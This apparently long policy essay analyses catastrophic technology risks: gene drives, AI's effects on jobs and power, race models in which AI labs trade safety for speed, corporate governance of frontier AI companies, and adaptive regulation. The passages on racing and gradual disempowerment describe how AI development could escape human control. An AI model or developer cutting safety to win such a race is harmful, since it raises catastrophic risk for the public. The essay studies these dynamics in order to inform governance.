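Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, so even a modest reduction would save many lives. These benefits could begin within a few years of a release, while ecological damage might take decades to appear. At a discount rate of 7%, $10 billion of damage in 60 years counts as about $170 million today, compared with $1.7 billion at 3%. A high rate therefore favours a technology whose benefits come early and whose harms come late.

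Freeman and Groom recommend raising the value assigned to natural services as incomes grow, since people become willing to pay more for those services. They think extinction needs a different method, based on the option value of keeping a species. For the mosquito, officials would have to compare that option value with the lives of the children who would die during the delay.

The money value of those children's lives depends on how officials treat income. If officials scaled the value of a life to average income, a life worth $10 million in the United States would be worth $100,000 in a country with a hundredth of its income. Freeman and Groom recommend "welfare weights", which count gains and losses for poorer people more heavily. Under their formula, someone with half the income of another person gets 2.4 times the weight. They proposed it for Britain, but applying it between these two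 countries would give the poorer country a weight of about 316 and raise the $100,000 to about $32 million, roughly three times the value of the American life. Officials can avoid both disparities by giving every life the same value.

Adding up harms and benefits cannot settle who should consent to a release of gene-drive mosquitoes. Mosquitoes cross borders, so one country's release could affect neighbours that had refused it. But if every affected community had a veto, one refusal could deprive millions of people of protection. In 2018, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main global treaty on nature, called for a separate risk assessment before each release. They also called for the free, prior and informed consent of affected indigenous peoples and local communities "where appropriate", which leaves governments to decide when it is required. In 2024, parties to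 the treaty's biosafety agreement welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives.

Burkina Faso had been one of the main places for preparatory work. In August 2025, the research group Target Malaria released genetically modified male mosquitoes there that did not carry a gene drive. Less than two weeks later, the government stopped all the group's activities in the country and ordered the destruction of its samples. The decision respected long-standing objections to the project, but it also ended a trial that could have taught researchers about releases without taking on the risks of a gene drive.

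In October 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which include governments and conservation groups, rejected a broader moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species by a single vote. They instead adopted a policy that neither endorses nor rules out synthetic biology in conservation and calls for precaution case by case. The close vote suggests that even people who share the aim of protecting nature disagree about whether to use this technology.

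### Jobs and power

Lashkari points out that an AI catastrophe need not kill anyone. His examples are mass unemployment, concentrated economic and political power, and the loss of personal fulfilment through work. The value of a statistical life cannot capture such harms because it prices only the risk of death.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys about chatbots to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no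 effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of lower demand for people starting their careers.

These findings can all be true, because a fall in hiring of young people in a few occupations barely changes a national total. That fall could still matter for decades. Studies of earlier mass layoffs, which were not caused by AI, found that many workers still earned less 10 or 20 years later. The new evidence covers only a few years and weaker models than those now in use, so larger losses remain possible.

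Suppose AI raises the incomes of people who earn $100,000 by a total of $120 million, and lowers the incomes of people who earn $50,000 by a total of $100 million. Total income rises by $20 million, so the change passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the poorer group's losses count 2.4 times as much, the change produces a net loss of about $120 million.

Many economists would rather leave the weights out and let governments redistribute income through taxes. If the winners paid the losers $110 million, both groups would be $10 million better off and the weights would no longer change the result. This works only if the payment is made, so an official who expects no compensation has good reason to use the weights. The 2023 US guide allowed agencies to use them, but the restored 2003 version contains no such method.

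Compensation is less helpful when people lose power as well as income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaced citizens in most of these roles, leaders would have less reason to listen to them. Citizens living on payments from the state or a few companies might be richer than before but unable to stop those payments from being cut.

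Control over the most powerful computers is already concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in its dataset, up from 40% in 2019. About three-quarters of the total was in the United States. These figures do not show that companies have gained political power, and competition may limit what any one company can do. Publishing model weights would widen access, but it could not be undone.

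Freeman and Groom recommend the same option-value approach for extinction and for "lock-in", a change that later generations cannot reverse. A society that loses money through a bad decision about AI can usually choose differently later. But if a decision leaves a small group in control, later voters may be unable to correct it, even if total income has risen.

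## How does commercial pressure affect safety?

Most companies that build AI models or sell synthetic DNA want to avoid causing a disaster. But precautions require time and money, and a company that takes them may lose business to one that doesn't.

### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms are developing similar products, and each can test carefully or carelessly. The table shows invented payoffs for one firm. The other faces the same choice.

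| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 50 | 20 |
| Firm is careless | 70 | 40 |

A firm earns 20 points more by being careless, whatever its rival does, so both firms are careless and earn 40 each. They would earn 50 each if both were careful, but if only one becomes careful, it earns 20. People therefore call such competition a "race to the bottom".

A penalty of 25 for carelessness reverses the result. A careless firm now earns 45 or 15, less than the 50 or 20 it would earn by being careful. Any penalty above 20 would have the same effect if careless firms always had to pay it. If regulators caught only half of them, the penalty would have to exceed 40.

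The firms may also restrain each other if they expect to compete again. Suppose each stays careful until the other cheats, after which both are careless for good. A firm that cheats gains 20 points once and then loses 10 in every later round, so cheating brings no net gain if the chance of another round is always at least two-thirds. This arrangement fails if a firm can hide its carelessness, or if it believes that the next product will settle who wins.

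### What race models add

AI companies also choose how much safety to give up, and they may not know how close their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with both features. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

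If no team knows any capabilities, each one reasons as follows:

1. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises the chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level, s, times e, so the expected gain is εse/µ.
2. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and its AI is now more dangerous. The expected loss is ε/n.
3. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1.

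The model also covers teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, the winner of a large field is probably a strong team that didn't need to cut corners. Reducing enmity between teams always helps. With five teams that know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

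The more surprising result is that information about the teams' capabilities adds to the danger. Teams cut safety to catch up when they know they are weak, or to stay ahead when they see a rival close behind. This result depends partly on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects the outcome. In that model, public information is safer than private information unless a small lead almost guarantees victory, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

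In both models, each side chooses its safety level once. Real companies can watch each other and respond, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this. Two firms advance while safety research improves at a steady rate, and if the leader gets too far ahead of that research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, they can hold back without government intervention, and racing is no longer stable. In between, either outcome can last. However, "low" here means low compared with the firms' own profits, ignoring other people's losses, so the firms may race at a level of risk that the public would reject.

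Holding back is harder if firms can hide their internal models, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In a related model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms may never stop if they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, and disaster is then certain. The paper quotes the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who said in January 2026 that they would prefer to slow down if their competitors did. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

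These results conflict less than they seem to. A laboratory has reason to cut corners on safety if it learns that a rival is close behind, but reason to slow down if it learns that the rival has done so. Some announcements convey both kinds of news. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability in its own system. Suppose its rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the laboratory has reached an important milestone, and that such findings occur in 60% of projects that have reached it and 20% of those that have not. A public warning would raise the rival's estimate to 75%. The rival may then speed up, which gives the laboratory a commercial reason to keep quiet, although proof of the danger also makes rushing less attractive.

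*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on the computing power they use for research would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

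The racing figures are assumptions taken from another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition to make the model reproduce them. The model's comparisons between policies are more useful. If one laboratory follows the speed limit alone, the others slow down only partly, so much of the danger remains. Safety audits without a speed limit do not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster. Six AI and chip companies accepted audits of this kind in a White House accord in September 2026. If every laboratory published its findings at once, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. In practice, they would also be giving those findings to foreign competitors.

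Some experimental evidence suggests that people race in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe steps and faster, unsafe ones. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would matter, but neither prediction held. People were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent did, and when they were falling behind. The researchers found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company may endanger everyone.

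### DNA suppliers and AI companies

DNA suppliers face something close to the two-firm game. A supplier that screens orders pays for software and for staff to check suspicious customers, but an honest customer gets the same DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen. The benefit of screening goes to the public, so the supplier can't easily charge customers for it.

The US government acknowledged in its November 2026 DNA screening policy that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy applies only to buyers with federal research money, so suppliers that serve only private customers still have little reason to pay for screening. Major US suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market.

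The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to assess new models, compared with months for earlier ones. People familiar with the testing blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Shorter testing is therefore weak evidence of carelessness unless outsiders know what the testers left out.

Two changes to written commitments are stronger evidence, because both companies cited their rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures.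 Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to keep such commitments on its own while competitors raced ahead.

Companies have also held products back. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, then released it less than a month later. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos in April 2026, which probably cost it more because most customers could not buy its strongest model. It is unclear how much revenue Anthropic gave up, because it has admitted underestimating how much computing power it would need and might not have been able to serve everyone anyway.

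### What investors can change

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026 and another $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In its prospectus, the company warned investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that the models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) sees a growing conflict between the company's commercial ambitions and its safety commitments.

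Anthropic's shareholders cannot simply vote for faster releases. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders will largely control the company through a special class of share, and a trust will take over once enough of them leave. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. But experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) point out that the company has wide leeway in how it measures that benefit. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy researcher at Cornell University, thinks the real test will come when pursuing it is costly.

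The record of similar arrangements is short and discouraging. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School found that only three companies have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors, according to Fortune (2026). The arrangement failed at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. OpenAI had a crisis in 2023, when its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. The third company is Anthropic. Three cases are too few to predict what will happen there, but OpenAI's board found that legal authority was not enough when staff and investors opposed its decision.

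Anthropic's spending commitments may constrain it more than its shareholders do. It has agreed to about $750 billion of computing costs, and must make some of the payments even if demand falls. The commitments equal about 11 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $16.8 billion. With the money from the share offering, it had nearly $240 billion, enough to survive a delayed product but less than a third of what it had committed to spend. A long pause would reduce its income without reducing most of these bills. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to ask whether the power to stop a release would remain after a missed revenue target.

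Investors can also have reasons to want more safety. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warns that safety failures can bring lawsuits, stricter regulation and a loss of trust among business customers. It also tells investors to watch whether safeguards slow down releases.

### When the market rewards safety

Commercial funding supports most frontier AI development, including much of the safety research inside companies. Competition also encourages companies to lower prices and make their products easier to use, which helps spread the benefits. For instance, cheap synthetic DNA helps small laboratories work on vaccines.

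Customers sometimes reward reliability too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products with it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little because it does not receive the full value its safety work creates for others.

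Losing customers can deter carelessness in the same way as a fine. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) considers the possibility that careless developers may be found out and lose their market. Suppose a careless firm in the two-firm game earns nothing if it is found out. If the chance of being found out is above 50%, each firm does better by being careful. If it is between about 29% and 50%, a firm does better by being careful only if its rival is careful too, so two careful firms would stay careful, but two careless firms would have no reason to change on their own.

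Amodei accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but thinks a careful and successful company can start a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he explains that rivals can copy such a company's published safety methods and have to match its good practices or lose talented staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

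In the two-firm game, this argument depends on where a careful firm's extra staff and customers come from. Suppose that being the only careful firm attracts staff and customers worth 25 points. A careful firm with a careless rival now earns 45, which is better than the 40 it would earn by being careless. If the 25 points come from the rival, the rival's payoff falls from 70 to 45, and it does better by becoming careful too. But if the new staff and customers would otherwise have avoided the industry, the rival still earns 70 and stays careless. By Amodei's own account, his recruits were choosing between companies, which fits the first case.

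Some good practices have spread among AI companies. Anthropic published a framework for handling dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within eight months. Governments were pressing companies for such policies at the same time, so competition may not be the only reason the practice spread. Companies also gave up less by publishing a framework than they would have by delaying a model. Two of the three later loosened their frameworks with competitors in mind.

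Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. He believes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead, and that its record justifies the strategy. Critics can reply that each new laboratory adds a competitor. In the race model with µ = 2 and e = 1, adding a third team that knows nothing about capabilities raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33%. The new company would have to improve safety elsewhere enough to offset that risk, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

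Amodei's own proposals suggest that the race to the top has limits. Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but Amodei thinks that limiting the pace of development requires coordination across the industry, some of it with government support. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus also indicates that the company will not slow down alone. Competition for staff and customers can spread a practice that is visible and demands little of a company, but it has not yet led a leading company to give up its position for long.

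### Political spending and regulatory capture

Companies also try to change the rules they compete under. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta, which lobbies on many issues besides AI, spent about $24 million that year.

Spending on elections is larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums show how much regulation matters to the donors, but not whether the money changed any law.

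Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. In October 2025, David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He thought the state laws the company encouraged were harming start-ups. The concern has a sound economic basis. If complying with a rule costs $5 million a year, a company with sales of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with sales of $10 million would spend half.

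Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported an exemption for smaller companies in California's 2025 AI law, which places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This is a good answer to concerns about start-ups, but large companies could still use regulation against each other. For example, a limit on the pace of development would slow the leader's growth but might also protect its lead. Fudenberg and Koh note that other critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms.

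Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Sacks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting AI companies design their own oversight. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering.

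Karpf's most specific criticism concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that the evaluators may not be independent if Anthropic's funders pay them well, but will eventually apply for jobs at the next desk if they earn a fifth as much as the employees there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

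Amodei wants legal requirements as well as voluntary measures. He has asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and in November he outlined wider legislation. That answers part of Karpf's objection, but the evaluators would not be independent if companies still chose and paid them. Governments could collect a fee from the companies and appoint the evaluators themselves, although they would still have to compete for people with the right skills.

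A rule can help the companies that ask for it and still serve the public. DNA suppliers that already screen orders would gain if the law forced cheaper competitors to do the same, and the public would face less risk from misused orders. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, cites industry support as one reason for the policy's political momentum, but also lists regulatory capture among the policy's risks. One protection against capture is to keep suppliers from writing the details. Under the new US policy, a government standards agency will set the screening requirements and test whether suppliers meet them.

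## How can rules change as knowledge grows?

Regulators who act before they understand a technology will probably get some of the rules wrong. Adaptive regulation gives them a planned way to find and correct the mistakes. To use it, they must commit to reviewing each rule and have new evidence when they do.

Few agencies have both studied the effects of their rules and revised them. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, examined 32 US initiatives for revising existing rules and found only five that did both. Some agencies changed their rules without studying the effects. The road safety agency did study the effects, but the staff interviewed knew of no rule it had adjusted as a result. Wegener (2026), in *Evidence-First Regulation*, argues that US rulemaking still focuses heavily on predicting what a rule will do.

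### Four features of new technologies

In *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, the legal scholars Arden Rowell and Jonathan Wiener identify four features of emerging technologies and propose a response to each.

| Feature | Response |
|---|---|
| Regulators start with little information | Make adaptive regulation the default and check how the rules performed |
| The technology keeps changing | Review and update the rules periodically |
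| Extreme harms or benefits are possible | Specify them in advance and plan with scenarios |
| People react to the rules by evading or opposing them | Prepare to cope with harm as well as prevent it |

If sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen only long sequences, a customer could avoid screening by ordering short pieces and joining them. Officials could extend screening to shorter sequences, but they would still want disease monitoring and vaccines in case someone evaded it.

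Learning from experience works poorly for extreme harms, because revising a rule after a catastrophe does little good. Wiener (2017), in *Risk Regulation and Future Learning*, notes that a risk of irreversible harm may justify acting first and studying afterwards. An adaptive rule can therefore start strict and loosen as evidence arrives.

### Staged approval and monitoring

Regulators can approve a product in stages, starting with a small group of people. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016) describes how the European Medicines Agency has tried this with medicines. The agency first approves a drug for the patients who stand to gain most, then widens access as data from those patients arrive. The first patients risk taking a drug that turns out to be harmful or useless, while other patients may have to wait for one that works.

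This arrangement fails if nobody acts on the later evidence. In 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker complete another trial. In 2019, that trial showed no benefit. The company opposed withdrawing the approval, and the FDA did not end it until 2023. Meanwhile, Congress gave the agency power to require that such trials be under way before approval.

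Monitoring after approval can reveal harms that trials are too small to detect. If a drug kills 1 in 10,000 patients, a trial of 3,000 will probably include no deaths, but there would be about 100 among a million users. McCray and colleagues considered the long-standing US reporting system weak, however, because it relied on busy doctors to suspect the drug, question their own choice of treatment and take the time to file a report.

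Reports are even less useful if the harm resembles a common illness. If 10,000 of those million users would have had a heart attack anyway, an extra 100 would be hard to distinguish from chance. The painkiller Vioxx had been on sale in the United States for five years when its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

In 2006, the US Institute of Medicine proposed reviewing all the evidence on each new drug after five years on the market. It wanted the office that approves drugs to share authority over the review with a separate safety office. The separate office matters because officials who approved a drug may be reluctant to conclude they made a mistake.

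### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms offer a new product to a limited number of customers under supervision, often with fewer rules or less risk of punishment. Regulators hope to learn how the product works and which rules needlessly obstruct it. If the product is harmful, it mainly hurts customers who have lost some of their usual protection.

Britain's financial regulator announced the first sandbox for financial technology in 2015, and more than 50 countries followed. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) reviews the first decade. Research on the British scheme found that it helped young firms raise capital, perhaps partly because investors treated admission as a stamp of approval. The research did not show whether the public benefited or whether regulation improved.

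The schemes were also expensive. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for a 2019 report said they had significantly underestimated the resources required. The report concluded that regulators could resolve most of the questions without a live test. An international scheme attracted 38 applications, but only two firms reached live testing.

Allen, a longtime critic of sandboxes, points out that regulators learn only about firms that volunteer. Companies that already comply have no reason to apply, and neither do those that claim the law does not cover them. Regulators may also start to champion the firms they admit. Canadian regulators kept special arrangements for cryptocurrency platforms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. These regulators tended to act on new risks only when the risks resembled familiar ones or had already caused visible harm.

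Hardly anyone has measured how sandboxes affect regulation, so this record does not prove that they fail. It does suggest that a regulator should first check whether advice and ordinary testing would answer the same questions. The European Union's AI Act requires member states to provide AI sandboxes, and The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) treats their promise of both innovation and safety as unproven.

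### Triggers

A trigger tightens a company's duties when a measured capability or harm passes a set level. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes triggers for governments' own use of AI, so that certain capabilities or patterns of incidents automatically lead to stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. Nobody has tested this framework. A writer in Harvard JOLT Digest suggests a similar approach for legislation, in which lawmakers pass laws now that take effect depending on what AI does.

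Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, compare rules that adjust automatically with rules that a regulator revises. Automatic rules work faster but can respond only to changes that regulators anticipated. They suit cases where regulators already have enough data to set the thresholds. For example, a carbon market in the north-eastern United States releases extra permits if the price rises too high.

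Triggers produce regular measurements, but a poor measure can miss the danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to make it possible to replace the measure as well as the threshold. For instance, a limit based only on the computing power used in training would miss improvements that developers make after training.

Even a good test can produce many false alarms. Suppose that 5 in 100 AI models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, the test would flag about 14, of which nearly 10 would be safe. Banning every flagged model would therefore block mostly safe ones and still miss about one dangerous model in ten. A sensible first response to a flag is a temporary hold and a more careful test.

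### Incident reports and investigations

Regulators can also learn from accidents and near misses. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident, examines near misses and keeps a database to find patterns. It recommends changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to adopt them for aircraft.

The board was once part of the transport department. In 1974, after cargo doors had failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft, critics charged that the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House had resisted the board's recommendations. Congress made the board independent the next year. According to McCray and colleagues, it has issued well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80%. That figure shows that the authorities take the investigations seriously, but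 not how many lives the changes saved.

When regulators learn from accidents, people are harmed before the rules change, and a slow response can leave more people harmed. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed and killed 189 people. An FAA analysis then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the fault. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second crash killed 157 people in March 2019.

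Bommasani and colleagues recommend a reporting system for AI and think existing agencies could handle some of the problems it uncovers. The comparison with aviation is limited because a plane crash is hard to hide, while a laboratory infection or a failed attempt to misuse an AI model may be known only to people who would rather not report it. Regulators could encourage reports by protecting people who promptly admit honest mistakes.

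### Reviews that never happened

A review clause obliges officials to re-examine a rule by a certain date. If they fail to do so, an outdated rule stays in force. A rule with a sunset clause lapses unless someone renews it, so the public may lose a protection it still needs if officials neglect the renewal.

US air quality standards show what regular review can achieve. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review them every five years and paid for a decade of research on airborne particles in time for upcoming reviews. The research helped the agency shift its limits from visible smoke to much smaller particles more closely linked to disease. But the agency often missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after opponents sued.

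McCray and colleagues found six policy statements that promised reviews every two, three or five years, but could not confirm that any had taken place. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*, report that the US workplace safety agency was still working through a backlog of first reviews under a 1980 law that generally calls for a review within ten years.

Britain has had similar trouble with reviews that the law generally requires. Departments completed only 40% of them on time, according to a 2021 finding cited in the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation* (2025). Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews* reports that 49 of the environment department's 56 reviews had fallen due, and that it had missed or been late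 with all of them.

The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, notes that departments face no penalty for ignoring the review requirement and may not want to expose past mistakes. It reports that Australia completes nearly all its reviews on time, partly because the government publicly names late departments. Britain has tried something similar, with mixed results. After senior officials made public commitments, the transport department completed 26 of 36 overdue reviews, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Update on progress against Departments' evaluation commitments* (2025). The energy department missed its 2025 deadline and a second one in April 2026, according to the committee's *Progress stalls on post implementation reviews* (2026).

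Setting firm dates for reviews seems to help. Bennear and Wiener found that US agencies held reviews more regularly when a law set the interval than when it only said "periodically", perhaps because people can sometimes enforce a deadline in court. Agencies also worked harder when a whole programme would lapse without renewal. But many officials thought the reviews under the 1980 law achieved little, so a regulator can hold reviews on time and still learn very little from them.

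### Liability and insurance

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, so it has a reason to look for dangers that the regulator has not noticed. Compulsory insurance helps ensure that victims are paid, and insurers can charge less to companies with better safeguards.

Both tools weaken when the possible harm exceeds what a company owns. Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve that chance and prevent $50 million of expected harm a year. But the firm cannot lose more than $1 billion, so the safeguard would save it only $500,000 a year. If the law required $10 billion of insurance and the premium matched the risk, the safeguard would save the firm about $5 million a year. The firm would need roughly $40 billion of cover before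 the safeguard paid for itself.

An insurer would also struggle to set that premium without a record of past losses. It might refuse to sell cover, which would amount to a ban, or charge every company the same, which would not reward safety.

Nuclear power shows how far the cost of an accident can exceed the cover that operators must hold. Japanese law made plant operators liable without limit but required only 120 billion yen of cover per site. The government later put the total cost of the Fukushima accident, including dismantling the reactors, at more than 20 trillion yen, over 160 times the required cover. The government had to provide money so that the plant's owner could stay in business and compensate victims.

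The United States makes nuclear reactor operators share the cost of a major accident at any plant. Their contributions and insurance together provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the companies' liability at that amount. A similar pool for AI developers or high-risk laboratories would give each one a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But it would not cover the cost of a severe pandemic, and victims might never be able to prove where the outbreak began.

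### How often should rules change?

A company is less likely to build a factory or laboratory if the rules may change before it has recovered the cost. IRGC adds that established firms have adapted to the existing rules, while regulators fear that frequent revision will look arbitrary. Companies may also delay complying with the current rule if they expect the next review to weaken it.

Each review also gives lobbyists another opportunity to influence the rules. McCray and colleagues suggest that public-interest groups may oppose regular reviews because companies can better afford to contest the same issues repeatedly. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that when the European Union considered revising its AI Act, critics warned that doing so under US pressure could undermine hard-won protections.

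Fixed rules can impose pointless costs for decades. Regulators began requiring manufacturers to add extra metal to cast parts because nobody fully understood the casting process. IRGC notes that engineers now understand it well, but the requirement remains. A planned review can also make a new rule easier to adopt, since its opponents know they will get another hearing.

Bennear and Wiener argue that reviews should be more frequent when knowledge changes quickly and less frequent when each review is costly. A simple example shows how to balance the two. Suppose a rule is ideal just after each revision, but the yearly cost of its flaws then grows by 4 points a year. Each revision costs 50 points, including firms' adjustments. The best interval is √(2 × 50 ÷ 4), or five years. If the technology changes four times as fast, so that the yearly cost grows by 16 points a year, the best interval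 is 2.5 years. In practice, legislators who set a review interval in law seldom explain their choice.

Regulators can make rule changes more predictable by announcing when they will review a rule, what evidence they will consider and which results would change it. They can also give companies time to adjust unless the danger is urgent. Neither step helps with harms that spread faster than officials can meet. If infections double every five days, a single case can become more than 260,000 in the 90 days between quarterly reviews. For such cases, governments need strict controls before release and emergency powers.

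### One product from trigger to review

Suppose a company has engineered a soil microbe that supplies nitrogen to maize, so farmers need less fertiliser. This example uses invented numbers to show how the tools could work together.

1. **Trigger.** The rules require special approval for any engineered microbe that survives more than 60 days in soil. This one survives for 90 days in the laboratory, so the company must seek approval and buy insurance.
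2. **Test.** Scientists chosen by the regulator study the microbe in sealed greenhouses. They find no harm to other plants, but a greenhouse cannot show what would happen near a river.
3. **Limited release.** Farmers use the microbe in 60 fields. If it escaped from 5% of fields, a trial of this size would have a 95% chance of detecting at least one escape, compared with 64% for a trial of 20 fields. The scientists find none.
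4. **Wider release and review.** The regulator allows use in 2,000 fields under a licence that expires after three years. In the second year, farmers report finding the microbe in nearby streams. The reports trigger an early review, and scientists find escapes from 9 of 300 randomly chosen fields, or 3%.

If the true escape rate was 3%, even a well-run trial of 60 fields had a 16% chance of showing no escapes. All nine escapes occurred close to streams, so the regulator bans the microbe there and renews the licence for other fields.

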